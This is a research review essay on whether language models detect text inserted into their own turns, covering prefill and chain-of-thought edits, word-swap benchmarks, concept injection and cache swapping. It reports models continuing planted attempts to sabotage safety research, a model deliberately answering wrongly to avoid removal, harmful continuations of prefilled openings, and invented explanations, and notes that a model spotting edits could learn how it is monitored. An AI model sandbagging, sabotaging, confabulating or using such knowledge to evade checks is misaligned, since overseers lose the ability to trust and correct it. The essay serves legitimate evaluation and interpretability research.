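Neither result rules out such a comparison. An option that the model picks one time in ten would still go unpicked in all seven trials about 48% of the time, so some of the "stable" preferences may have been fairly mild. Choosing that option would add only about 2.3 nats of surprise. A foreign style adds a little surprise at almost every token, so a model that judged the message as a whole would respond more to style than to opinion, as the Claude models did. But a reader who knew how Claude usually writes would show the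 same pattern without access to its probabilities.

Resistance is better evidence of the model's own dispositions, because the model returned to a preference that didn't appear in the text. But it could have done this by answering the question afresh, as a new copy of the model would, and the text-only design can't distinguish that from retrieving a stored intention. Asvin G. and Lindsey address this problem by swapping cached states in Llama-3.1-70B while keeping the text the same.

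### What awareness does to tests that rely on prefills

Wang and colleagues list several reasons why newer models might refuse to continue a harmful record. A model may be better behaved, which is all the test is meant to measure. It may also be better at recognising that the earlier actions were wrong or that it didn't take them, or it may have realised that it is being tested. In the team's test with 500 harmful transcripts, GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time and the older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. Opus 4.5 said most often that something had been wrong, in about 48% of cases, and most other models did so in fewer than 10%.

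Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the records, so awareness that they were inserted is a serious possible explanation for its good behaviour. However, the team asked about authorship only after the model had written its next message. In the preference experiments, imitating the model's own style removed nearly all detection but reduced resistance by less, which suggests that much of the resistance would remain without awareness. It is unknown whether this also holds for sabotage. Testers could find out by rewriting harmful records in the tested model's style and checking whether it becomes more willing to continue them.

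Developers already publish results from tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a score for "full-turn prefill susceptibility", which tracks concerning behaviour after a tester has planted harmful messages in the model's voice. Outside testers also gave models unfinished work in which someone had already begun to compromise safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic called the result disappointing but thought the weakness fairly narrow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 continued in 1% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none.

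These figures measure resistance, not how often the model realised the earlier steps weren't its own. Mythos Preview's higher rate could mean it was more willing to do harm, or that it more readily accepted the planted actions as its own and tried to be consistent with them. Asking the model at the end of each trial whether the earlier steps were its own, and including a control set of its genuine transcripts, would help separate these two explanations.

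The Institute did measure a related ability, telling tests from real use. When asked, Opus 4.8 distinguished records of real use from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. It mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 1.2% of the continuation trials. A model can suspect a test without doubting that it wrote its earlier messages, and vice versa, so a low rate of one doesn't establish a low rate of the other.

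Anthropic used a partial remedy in a different test of Mythos Preview. It collected internal programming sessions in which a model had taken a destructive step, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before that step, and let each model continue. Because sessions from another model might have affected what a model did next, Anthropic used sessions from both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both sets. Using both sources shows whether the ranking of the models depends on which one produced the history, but it doesn't remove a model's awareness that the history was inserted.

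Whether a model notices inserted text also matters outside testing. Some proposals for AI control, which aims to keep a model safe even if it can't be trusted, have a person or a weaker trusted model replace suspicious parts of the untrusted model's output. A model that notices the changes learns that its output is being checked, and may learn which outputs are left unchanged.

Anthropic does not allow prefilled openings for its newest models, so outside researchers can repeat only the part of the preference experiment that inserts complete replies. When asked the standard question, Opus 4.5 detected these insertions least often.

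## Altered reasoning and harmful openings placed in a model's mouth

Researchers who run an openly available model can rewrite its private reasoning as well as its replies. Developers may want to edit that reasoning to shorten it, to remove a step that leads towards unsafe output, or to give a weaker model a stronger one's reasoning to start from. Researchers alter it to find out whether the model's answer depends on it. Any of these uses could fail if the model notices the edit and changes its behaviour.

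### Edits to written reasoning

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3. The problems came from a set of graduate-level science questions, a broad exam-style benchmark and a 2025 mathematics competition. The team altered half of the models' reasoning texts, gave each text back to the model as its own, and asked whether anyone had modified it. They warned the model in the system prompt that the text might have been modified.

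Some edits only inserted one irrelevant step. Others deleted the second half of the reasoning, paraphrased a long stretch of it, or replaced it with another model's reasoning on the same problem. In one version of the test, the model saw finished reasoning and gave its verdict in the visible answer. In the other, it saw only the first half and had to mention any change as it continued reasoning.

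The four models scored modestly above the 50% accuracy that guessing would give, and many of their scores were not statistically different from it. On the science and general questions, most results were no better than chance even with half the reasoning removed. Models did best with the irrelevant insertions. In early tests without the warning, they scored at chance, and the team dropped that condition.

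The result for replaced reasoning is the most informative because small surprises add up over a long text. A model that used its own probabilities would have far more evidence against a whole chain of reasoning from another model than against one odd sentence. Yet the models detected the replacement only modestly better than chance. One possible explanation is that the four models reason in such similar styles that the replacement was not very surprising. Comparing the token probabilities could test this.

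In another test, the team altered every text, told the model what kind of change to look for, and asked where it was. Models found a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time. On the general questions, they found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% (GPT-OSS) and 89.5% (Qwen) of the time. When the inserted step was instead relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the one before, accuracy on the original yes/no question fell well below chance. So the successes came mostly from sentences that any reader would find out of place.

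Napa and colleagues also gave each model another model's reasoning and asked it to spot edits. The models did about as well as on their own reasoning, and GPT-OSS and Kimi scored slightly higher on other models' texts. The team concludes that models detect abnormal reasoning in general and that self-awareness plays no part. That is a little strong, because the test gives no sign of a large advantage for a model's own reasoning but could have missed a small one. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, and a difference between two such accuracies by about 10.

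The paper extends an informal study from November 2025, in which another team edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and told the models that half the trials would contain an edit. When the team replaced one sentence of a mathematical argument with a claim to be a pirate, R1 reported tampering in 42.2% of cases and GPT-OSS in 1.4%. The team had trouble explaining to GPT-OSS that a user could edit its reasoning, so its low rate may partly reflect confusion about the question.

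In that study, R1 wrongly reported tampering in 0.1% of untouched trials on marketing questions. When the team told it that it would be removed if it performed too well, it chose wrong answers on purpose, and its false reports rose to 20%. It often identified the right answer but had a reason to give another, and it treated this conflict in its own reasoning as evidence of interference.

In another test, the team told R1 to play a harmful medical assistant and inserted a thought about giving ethical, accurate advice. R1 called the thought foreign in 38% of cases, compared with 2% when nothing was inserted, and its final answers were still harmful 92% of the time. R1 might well have written such a thought in its usual role, but here it called the thought foreign because the thought clashed with the assigned character. A model playing that character is also unlikely to produce such a thought,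 so R1 could have identified it as foreign by reading its instructions or by comparing it with its own prediction of what it would write.

### Harmful openings

Inserted text clashes even more obviously with the model's usual character when it is harmful. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 harmful requests. Each model answered every request once naturally and once after the researchers had written the opening of its reply. They then asked the model, in the wording of Lindsey's experiment, whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

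The main results cover the requests where the opening changed the outcome, usually from a refusal to a harmful answer. On these, models claimed to have meant 25.3% of the prefilled replies on average. That figure needs the comparison with natural replies, because the models claimed only about 48% of those. They disowned more than half of the replies they had really written. The researchers define a recognition gap:

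$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{natural reply}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{prefilled reply})$$

The rate at which models claimed replies as their own was on average about 23 percentage points higher for natural replies than for prefilled ones. This gap, $\Delta$, corresponds to a balanced accuracy, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\Delta)$, of about 61%. Qwen3-14B did best, claiming 86.8% of its natural replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small gaps or none, and Gemma 3 4B claimed prefilled replies more often than natural ones.

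Disowning a prefilled reply may not always be the right answer, because the researchers wrote only the opening and the model wrote the rest. If the model answers that it meant the reply, it is wrong about the opening but arguably right about the rest. Lindsey's "bread" example avoids this problem because the inserted word is the whole reply.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. A small classifier, trained on labels from GPT-4.1, sorted each answer into claiming or rejecting the reply and agreed fairly well with people's judgments, but many answers did neither. Qwen3-4B's "I do not create or generate explicit or inappropriate content" counted as claiming the reply, while Llama 3.1 8B's "I cannot provide information or guidance on illegal or harmful activities" counted as rejecting it. In the Qwen family, 62.5% of the claims restated ethical principles, and only 10.6% plainly said that the reply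 was intentional. None of Gemma's claims were that direct. The 25.3% therefore includes many answers in which a model never said it had meant the harmful text.

When models did disown a reply, they seldom mentioned any mismatch with what they had been about to say. About half of Llama's rejections cited its policies, and about half of Gemma's blamed a failure of its safety systems. Qwen mostly said that it hadn't intended the reply, without giving a reason. Further experiments suggested that the signal depended largely on refusal-related processing.

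Nguyen and colleagues ran a control with harmless openings to test whether the models were reacting to harm or to the insertion itself. They took text the same model had written about an unrelated subject, such as photosynthesis, cut it to the length of the harmful opening, and placed it at the start of the reply. The table shows the share of replies, across all requests, that each model claimed to have meant.

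| Model | Natural reply | Harmful opening | Harmless, unrelated opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 28.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.7% | 40.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.9% | 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.5% | 35.4% | 14.2% |

The two Qwen models said they had written replies that opened with irrelevant text as often as they said so of their natural replies. Their apparent recognition of harmful openings therefore came from the harm. The Gemma models denied writing the harmless openings even more often than the harmful ones, so harm can't explain their answers. But any reader would suspect a mistake on seeing a passage about photosynthesis in reply to an unrelated request, so the control can't show whether the Gemma models noticed the oddness or had access to an earlier state.

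The models' answers also depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, Qwen3 8B and 14B denied it virtually every time, even when someone had. Llama 3.1 8B denied tampering for 97.5% of its natural replies and 83.4% of the prefilled ones. A model could call a reply an accident and still deny that anyone had interfered. With a system prompt that made the assistant insecure and eager to please, Llama claimed only about 8% of both its natural and prefilled replies, and the gap between them disappeared. A change of personality shouldn't erase a stored record of what the model had intended, though it could stop the model from reporting it.

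### Training models to disown inserted text

Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned nine of the models to claim their natural replies and disown the prefilled ones. They tried three training methods and tested the models on 584 requests from a benchmark left out of the training. All three methods widened the gap in every model with 8 billion parameters or more. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 20.7 points to between 63 and 67. Most of the increase came from the model claiming its own replies more often, from 39.9% of the time before training to between 71% and 80% afterwards. The rate at which it claimed prefilled replies fell from 19.2% to between 4.1% and 16.4%.

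The improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering, where Llama's gap fell from 12.7 points before training to between 0 and 5.3 points. If training had taught the model to consult its earlier forecast, results should have improved with both wordings. But natural replies to harmful requests were mostly refusals, and the prefilled ones were often harmful answers, so a model could do well more easily by using only the text, claiming refusals and disowning everything else.

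Training also made most of the models more likely to continue a harmful opening, even though it had only rewarded their answers to the later question. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of harmful openings that ended in a harmful reply rose from 39.6% to at least 66%. Using a second, larger safety classifier, the researchers found an increase in nearly every model. They suggest this happens because the model uses the same weights to answer the question and to continue the reply, so training on one alters the other. They recommend checking a model's output independently rather than relying on the model's own reports.

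### A word replaced again and again

Both of these studies ask the model about its text, and the question itself may prompt suspicion. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, instead altered the text while the model was replying and checked whether the model remarked on it. Whenever the model wrote "the", software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. The benchmark pairs 100 simple factual questions with 100 neutral replacement words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a term for a kind of shared false memory. Nineteen openly available models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, each completed all 10,100 combinations. Three of the 19 models then judged the replies by majority vote.

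Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, with the Qwen2.5 models doing so most often. They explicitly stated that someone or something had swapped a word in less than 0.1% of replies overall, and no model did so in more than 1.3%. Model size made no clear difference. The "Mandela effect" hint raised the rate of remarks from 16% to 22%, but it also raised the share of incoherent or fixated replies from 78% to 89%.

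When models did remark on the word, they usually gave an innocent explanation. Qwen2.5 72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!". Gemma 3 27B, after several mentions of scarves, said it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5 14B blamed a typing error in the user's question. These explanations resemble the reasons people in the choice-blindness experiments gave for choices they had never made. In Cetoli's setup, the model always wrote its most probable token, so it had favoured "the" just before each swap, and a model that could retrieve that prediction would have had a true explanation available every time.

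Models gave almost no correct reports, partly because the software kept replacing "the" while they commented on the problem, which corrupted any attempt to name the missing word. Qwen2.5 32B wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern", which may have been a correct report before the software changed it. A fairer test would stop the replacements once the model began to comment, or ask about them in a later turn. Even a correct report wouldn't show that the model had accessed the forecast, since a reader can tell from the grammar that "scarf" stands where "the" belongs.

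Cetoli also measured how uncertain the models were over the eight tokens after each swap. Average surprise was higher than in an unaltered reply for all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. The size of the increase had little to do with how often a model commented on the swapped word. GPT-OSS 20B had the largest increase, 0.54 nats, and commented in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5 14B had an increase of 0.18 nats and commented in 46%.

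The rise shows that the models found the following text harder to predict, which would probably be true of garbled text from anyone, though Cetoli takes it as a sign that every model registers the interference internally. The comparison is also loose because it sets tokens after a swap against the average for a whole clean answer, not against the same positions in a clean answer. Placing the garbled text in a user's message would help show whether a model reacts differently when the damaged words are supposed to be its own.

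### Disowning text because it is out of character

All these designs share a weakness, because a model can disown text for reasons an outside reader could also notice, such as the text being wrong, harmful, irrelevant or unlike the character the model is playing. Lindsey points out that Anthropic trains Claude models to withstand prefills, which makes the assistant fairly skilled at spotting "out of character" words and moving away from them. Such a model will often say, correctly, that it didn't mean a strange reply, and to do so it needs only a good idea of how the assistant normally behaves.

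Testing this explanation requires varying the content and the author of a reply independently. Nguyen's main comparison changes both at once, because the natural replies are mostly refusals and the inserted ones lead mostly to harmful answers. The harmless opening adds a third case, which is enough to attribute the whole gap to content for the Qwen models. The comparison still lacks a separate case for harmful replies that the model wrote itself. Some natural replies were harmful, so researchers could compare how often a model disowns those with how often it disowns inserted replies of similar harmfulness. If the rates matched, the model's answers would depend on the content of the reply and not on who wrote it.

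To pass as the model's own work, the insertions should also be correct, harmless, relevant and in its usual style, and differ from its own output only in saying something it would rarely say. The preference questions used by Wang and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions, and on them the Claude models' detection nearly vanished once the insertions imitated their ordinary replies. Napa's paraphrases meet most of the conditions, but a faithful paraphrase gives the model little reason to object, so failing to notice one is weak evidence that it can't consult its forecast.

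The outside-reader test would also help. Napa's control had the same model judge its own and other models' reasoning, which tests only whether familiar text is easier to judge. Adding the outside-reader test to Nguyen's study and Cetoli's benchmark would take little extra work, since it means giving each transcript to several models.

None of these controls can distinguish a model that retrieves its earlier forecast from one that works it out again. The wording of a question can also push a model towards judging the text. In their test of prefill detection, Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply, then asked it to check for an abrupt change of style and for an opening in "someone else's" voice. A model that follows those instructions will inspect its words, so a correct verdict is evidence of access to earlier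 states only if the verdict also changes when researchers alter the stored states and leave the words alone.

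## Injecting a concept before a prefilled word

In his prefill experiment, first published in October 2025, Lindsey changed a model's stored activations without changing the text of the conversation. He ran it on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and on unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals.

The user first asks the model what word it thinks about when it reads a short everyday sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and tells it to answer immediately. Lindsey prefilled the assistant's turn with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically answer that it was an accident, as any reader of the transcript would. Lindsey tested whether a model changes its answer when the concept of bread is injected into the activations before the word.

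### Making a concept vector and adding it

A concept vector stands for a concept inside one particular model. To make one for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread." and recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, on the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words, including "gondolas", "vinegar" and "justice", and subtracted their average:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h(\text{bread}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h(b)$$

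Here $h(b)$ is the activation recorded for the word $b$. The subtraction removes what all such requests share, for instance that a user wants information and that a reply is about to begin, and leaves what is specific to bread. Lindsey made vectors for 50 words this way, mostly plural nouns such as "trumpets" and "volcanoes".

Concept injection means adding such a vector to a model's activations while it processes some other text. In the prefill experiment, Lindsey added it at every token $t$ of the sentence and nowhere else:

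$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The experiment used strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 at layers spread evenly through the model. At strength 1, the added vector is as large as the difference between a request about bread and the average request. At 16, it is far larger than any such difference in the recordings.

The vector enters at one layer, so it changes the sentence's activations only from that layer upwards and leaves the cached keys and values below that layer unchanged. When the model then processes the assistant's marker, the prefilled word and the user's question, its attention heads in the higher layers can read the altered keys and values.

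Lindsey calls the injection retroactive, which confused some readers. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked how a change to an earlier turn could matter if the model rereads the whole conversation for every reply. Another answered that the experiment interferes with that rereading. The vector is present whenever the model processes the sentence, and the model never sampled the prefilled word.

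The vector comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, so adding it to the model's activations during the sentence might produce a state resembling a plan to say "bread". If the model checks the prefilled word against its earlier plan, it should then say it intended the word, even though the text hasn't changed.

### Measuring acceptance

Lindsey formed 50 random sentence-word pairs and, for each pair, sampled up to 20 tokens of the model's answer at temperature 1. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model had claimed to intend the word, or had apologised or called it an accident. The apology rate is the share of answers in the second group.

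An answer that accepts the word and then takes it back counts as an acceptance. The 20-token limit would often cut off the retraction anyway, so the apology rate measures a model's first reaction more than its considered view. The judge had only two options, and neither fits an answer that doesn't claim or disown the word. Strong injections can make a model's text incoherent, and Lindsey's grading checks for this separately in the experiment on injected "thoughts" but not in this one.

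### Results by layer and model

In Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept lowered the apology rate within a range of layers, and the effect peaked slightly over halfway through the model. Lindsey calls the reduction significant and shows the rates in charts, but gives no percentages in the text.

In two of Lindsey's other tasks, where Opus 4.1 had to notice an injected concept or name it, injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Injecting at that depth had no useful effect on the apology rate. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms to report a "thought" and to check whether an output agrees with one.

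To compare models, he took the largest reduction that any combination of layer $\ell$ and strength $\alpha$ produced:

$$R = \max_{\ell,\,\alpha}\left[\min(A_{\text{none}},\, A_{\text{other}}) - A_{\text{match}}\right]$$

$A_{\text{none}}$ is the apology rate without injection, $A_{\text{other}}$ is the rate with an unrelated concept injected, and $A_{\text{match}}$ is the rate with the prefilled word's concept injected. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the largest reductions, and many of the other models had smaller ones.

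Taking the maximum can make noise look like an effect. If a model apologises 90% of the time regardless of the injection, the rate measured with 50 trials per setting has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The lowest of 50 independent settings would then be about 10 points too low on average. The strict baseline partly offsets this, but a small reduction in a weaker model could still be noise. Noise is a much less likely explanation for Opus 4.1, where the reduction extended over a range of layers.

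The ranking is also hard to interpret. Lindsey notes that the Claude models he tested differ in many ways, so the advantage of the two Opus models might come from their general ability, their training as assistants, or something else.

### What the controls exclude

To test whether the reduction came from a general disturbance, Lindsey injected the vector for a random other word, such as "volcanoes", while leaving "bread" in the reply. The reduction depended on the injected concept matching the prefilled word. This result also largely addresses the concern about incoherent answers, because an unrelated vector of similar strength should garble the text about as often.

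To check whether the concept acts on the answer directly, Lindsey added the vector to the user's question about whether the word was an accident. The apology rate didn't fall in the same way, so the concept had to be present before the word.

The injection might also simply overwrite the sentence, so that the model loses the information that it is about a painting. Lindsey gave models the same sentences with the same injections, asked them to repeat each sentence, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact sentence. Models could still do this at strengths and layers where the injection affected their other answers.

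However, the model's ability to repeat a sentence is only weak evidence that it still understands the sentence in the same way. Lindsey suggests that the model may use attention heads in early layers to transcribe text. An injection halfway through the model doesn't change the cached entries in those layers, so the model could still copy the words even if its later layers now represent the sentence as related to bread.

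### The reasons models invent

When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also explained why it had come to mind. In the crooked painting example from Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, the model wrote that it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting. It then backed away from this account. Lindsey attributes this to the model recognising how bizarre the account was. In his other example, the invented reason was plausible enough for the model to assert it with confidence.

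These explanations are false however the model came to accept the word, because the real cause was a vector that Lindsey had added. A model can therefore be sensitive to an earlier state and still be wrong about where that state came from. A developer who asked a model why it wrote something might get an answer that depends partly on the earlier state and is partly false, and could not tell from the words which part depends on the state.

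In the short story, the model explained "bread" by connecting it to the sentence. This is what one would expect if the injection had made the sentence itself seem related to bread. But a model that had only a record of having planned the word could also have made up such a connection, so the example is weak evidence.

### A circuit for checking words against plans

Lindsey's candidate for the circuit that compares the word with the earlier forecast is the "concordance head", a term from earlier Anthropic research on attention. Its attention score would measure how well the two match:

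$$\text{score} = (W_Q\, r_{\text{word}}) \cdot (W_K\, r_{\text{plan}})$$

The vectors $r_{\text{word}}$ and $r_{\text{plan}}$ are the residual stream at two positions, one that carries the word in the transcript and an earlier one that carries the model's forecast. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned query and key maps. If the score is high, the head would pass on the content of the earlier position. If the word and the forecast disagree, the head would attend elsewhere and pass on different content. Later layers could use this difference to produce either "I meant it" or an apology.

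A circuit like this could help with ordinary prediction, because how surprising the last few words were is a clue to how predictable the next ones will be. Lindsey notes that a model could compute a word's likelihood from scratch at the word's own position, but he thinks his results suggest that some models reuse computations from earlier positions. Training as an assistant might strengthen this mechanism, because users often try to jailbreak models with prefills. Anthropic describes all the proposed mechanisms as speculative in its summary.

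The proposal also leaves open where the plan is stored. A model's forecast of its first word must exist at the last position before the reply, but Lindsey added the vector only to the earlier sentence. A concordance head could therefore have read "bread" directly from the altered sentence, or from the last position before the reply if the altered sentence had changed the forecast there. Reading it from the sentence would amount to checking whether the word suits the sentence, whereas reading it from the later position would be closer to consulting an intention.

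### The recomputation objection

Lindsey designed the injection to distinguish a model that retrieves its forecast from one that recomputes it. However, the injection also changes the material the model would use to recompute its answer.

Let $s$ be the activations on the sentence, $F(s)$ the forecast that the model derives from them, and $C(w, f)$ a verdict from comparing a word $w$ with a forecast $f$. A model that retrieves its forecast uses the value of $F(s)$ that it computed before the reply. A model that recomputes applies $F$ to $s$ again when it reaches the question. Adding the vector to the sentence turns $s$ into $s + \alpha v$, and both models then return

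$$C\big(w,\; F(s + \alpha v)\big).$$

Both accept "bread" if the altered sentence now leads to "bread" as the natural answer. Another of Lindsey's experiments indicates that it can. He used the same opening message and the same kind of injection on the sentence, but let the model answer for itself. A judge then chose which of ten words the answer most resembled. The judge picked the injected word much more often than the 10% expected from guessing, and the models could still repeat the sentence exactly. The injection therefore changed what the models would have said, so "bread" was no longer an odd reply for a model in that state.

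*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar effect in openly available models. Its experiments used questions that called for a particular noun without containing it. Adding a vector at one position near the end of the question, usually its last word, reliably made the target noun more frequent in the answer, so researchers can influence the answer before the model begins to reply.

One LessWrong commenter put the objection in everyday terms, suggesting that activating bread-related features may have made the model less sure that the original text was unrelated to bread, until it tried to reason through the connection. That would also explain why Opus 4.1 first accepted the word and then backed away from its explanation.

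A recomputing model would pass all of Lindsey's controls. With the vector for "volcanoes" injected on the sentence, it would predict something about volcanoes and still disown "bread". With the vector injected on the later question, it would reread the unaltered sentence and again disown "bread". In every condition, it could repeat the sentence using information from the lower layers. The controls exclude several uninteresting explanations, but none distinguishes a stored plan from an altered reading of the sentence.

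A comparison with ordinary text would help. One of Lindsey's 50 sentences is "Fresh bread was baking in the oven." If "bread" were prefilled as the reply to that sentence, a model should accept it without any injection, and we could explain this without supposing that the model had consulted a plan. Researchers could measure how much the apology rate falls when the sentence is about bread, then test whether injection has any effect that changing the text does not.

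### Two arguments against the objection

The difference in layers is some evidence against the simplest form of the objection. Injecting the concept about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers made the model name the concept when asked for a word, but didn't make it accept the prefilled word. If being inclined to say "bread" directly made the model accept it, the same layer should have worked for both.

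But depth could explain this. To name a concept, a model has to retrieve it and write it out, whereas to accept a prefilled word, it has to retrieve the concept, compare it with the word and turn the result into a verdict. An injection two-thirds of the way up leaves fewer layers for this work than one just over halfway up. A model that retrieves its earlier forecast would also run short of layers, since that forecast would form even higher up. So the layer difference shows that a model can be ready to say the word without accepting it, but it isn't evidence for either account of where the comparison gets its forecast.

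The other argument is that an injected concept may not act like a change in the text. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three small models had to identify which of several words had received an injected concept. As a control, the researchers left the activations alone and replaced a word in the text with either the concept's name or a random vocabulary word. The models identified the replaced word only 0.87% to 11.13% of the time, with no consistent advantage for the concept's name. Writing a concept into the text therefore didn't reproduce the effect of injecting it, and the paper attributes the injection result to the detection of abnormal activations.

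This weakens the idea that injecting "bread" is equivalent to mentioning bread. But the recomputation objection requires only that the injected sentence make "bread" a more likely answer, and Lindsey's naming experiment directly supports this. The control also used a different task. It asked models to locate an oddity, whereas the prefill experiment made them more willing to accept one.

### What is left of the claim about intentions

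Lindsey concludes that some models recall their prior intentions. Anthropic's summary says that the model "isn't just re-reading what it said" but is referring back to an internal representation of what it planned to do.

This is partly right. The words were identical in every condition, so the text alone can't explain the change in Opus 4.1's answers. The model also can't have been working only from the raw words, because the injection left their lower-layer representation intact. When the model judged the prefilled word, it relied on information in the layers above the injection, which it had computed while processing the sentence, before the word appeared. This satisfies Lindsey's requirement that a state affect a report by an internal route.

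The model may have read an interpretation of the sentence there, not a plan for the reply. Lindsey describes a spectrum from raw inputs to finished intentions, and the injection shows only that Opus 4.1 read something beyond raw inputs. The word "intention" suggests that it read a finished intention, which the experiment doesn't show. When a transformer re-reads a sentence, it reads cached activations that it computed earlier, so the phrase "isn't just re-reading" also describes much of its ordinary processing.

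The experiment also gives little evidence of how often the model relies on this information without an injection. The model would not have chosen "bread" after a sentence about a painting, but the word also doesn't suit the sentence, and the model may disown it for that reason. Adding the concept to the sentence removes that mismatch. Anthropic suggests that the model uses similar mechanisms in natural conditions, but the injection results would look the same if it normally judged whether the word suits the sentence. Better evidence would come from words that a reader would find natural but the model would not have chosen, such as "museum" in the invented gallery example.

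Researchers could separate the two accounts by changing the sentence and the forecast independently. They would run the model with and without the injection, then build a cache that takes the sentence's entries from one run and the entries between the sentence and the reply from the other. The model would then process the prefilled word and the question using this cache. The table shows the predicted reaction to a prefilled "bread".

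| Sentence entries | Entries just before the reply | Model that retrieves its forecast | Model that recomputes from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | Disowns it | Disowns it |
| From the injected run | From the injected run | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Unaltered | From the injected run | Accepts it | Disowns it |
| From the injected run | Unaltered | Disowns it | Accepts it |

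Lindsey's experiment covers the first two rows, where the accounts' predictions are the same. Testing the mixed caches would distinguish the accounts, though a model that combined both sources could give intermediate results.

### Replications and replies

Outside researchers can't add vectors to Claude's activations, so independent tests must use openly available models. Most have studied a different task from the same paper, in which the model is told that someone may have injected a thought and asked whether it detects one. The replications and critiques that Singh and colleagues list under concept-injection detection concern this task, including Vogel's replication in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

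Several objections to the detection task have less force against Lindsey's prefill experiment. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models can sense that something abnormal has happened but can't tell which concept was involved. Singh and colleagues ask whether detection is only sensitivity to an irregularity. But an irregularity should make a model more suspicious of its earlier turn, and the injection made Opus 4.1 less suspicious. The effect also depended on which concept Lindsey injected, so a general sense of abnormality can't account for it.

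Another common concern is that injection biases models towards "yes". *Introspection or entropy?* found that injecting a concept into open models also made them answer "yes" more often to unrelated factual questions. Such a bias could lower the apology rate, since "yes" is a natural way to accept the word, but the unrelated concepts in Lindsey's control should have produced the same bias.

A comment on *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* suggests that injection may simply incline a model to work the concept smoothly into the assistant's half of the conversation. Claiming to have detected a thought, or to have meant "bread", would then be a way to mention bread without recognizing any internal state. This explanation doesn't fit well with the control in which Lindsey injected the concept during the user's question. The inclination to talk about bread should have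 been at least as strong there, but the apology rate didn't fall in the same way.

Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. Lindsey used one question and one opening message for the prefill experiment, and he warns that results may depend significantly on the prompt. He reports informally that the Opus models did substantially worse on the naming task when he dropped "Answer immediately" from the opening message. *Latent Introspection* found that injecting a concept into an earlier turn had a negligible effect on a Qwen model's answers until the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier internal states. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* found no strict case of thought detection in a much larger open model. A negative result from an open-model version of the prefill test would mean little unless the test used several wordings.

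Another LessWrong commenter objected to the whole method, comparing injection to tapping people on the shoulder and concluding from their reaction that they could also feel their own heartbeat. Lindsey concedes a related point, that injection puts models in a situation that never occurs in training. The closest follow-up, by Asvin G. and Lindsey, avoids artificial vectors by taking the replacement states from the model's own processing of another prompt. But that prompt names the topic of the inserted text, so the recomputation objection applies there too.

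## Swapping the stored states that precede an answer

Just before a model replies, its activations must hold some prediction of the reply's first word. Several studies have tested whether they also hold information about later words and topics, either by reading the activations or by moving them from one run to another.

### Plans that form before the words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, on phrases such as "Madison Square Garden is located in". They copied the activation vector at the last token and used it to replace the last vector in an unrelated prompt. If the model then writes "New York City", that single vector carried information about more than the next token. With a starting prompt trained to draw this information out, they could predict the token after next with about 48% accuracy, compared with 20%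 for a baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow each other.

This accuracy peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. This matters for self-reports because a forecast that forms in the middle layers leaves later positions more layers in which to use it. The team tested forecasts at most four tokens ahead, and only where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

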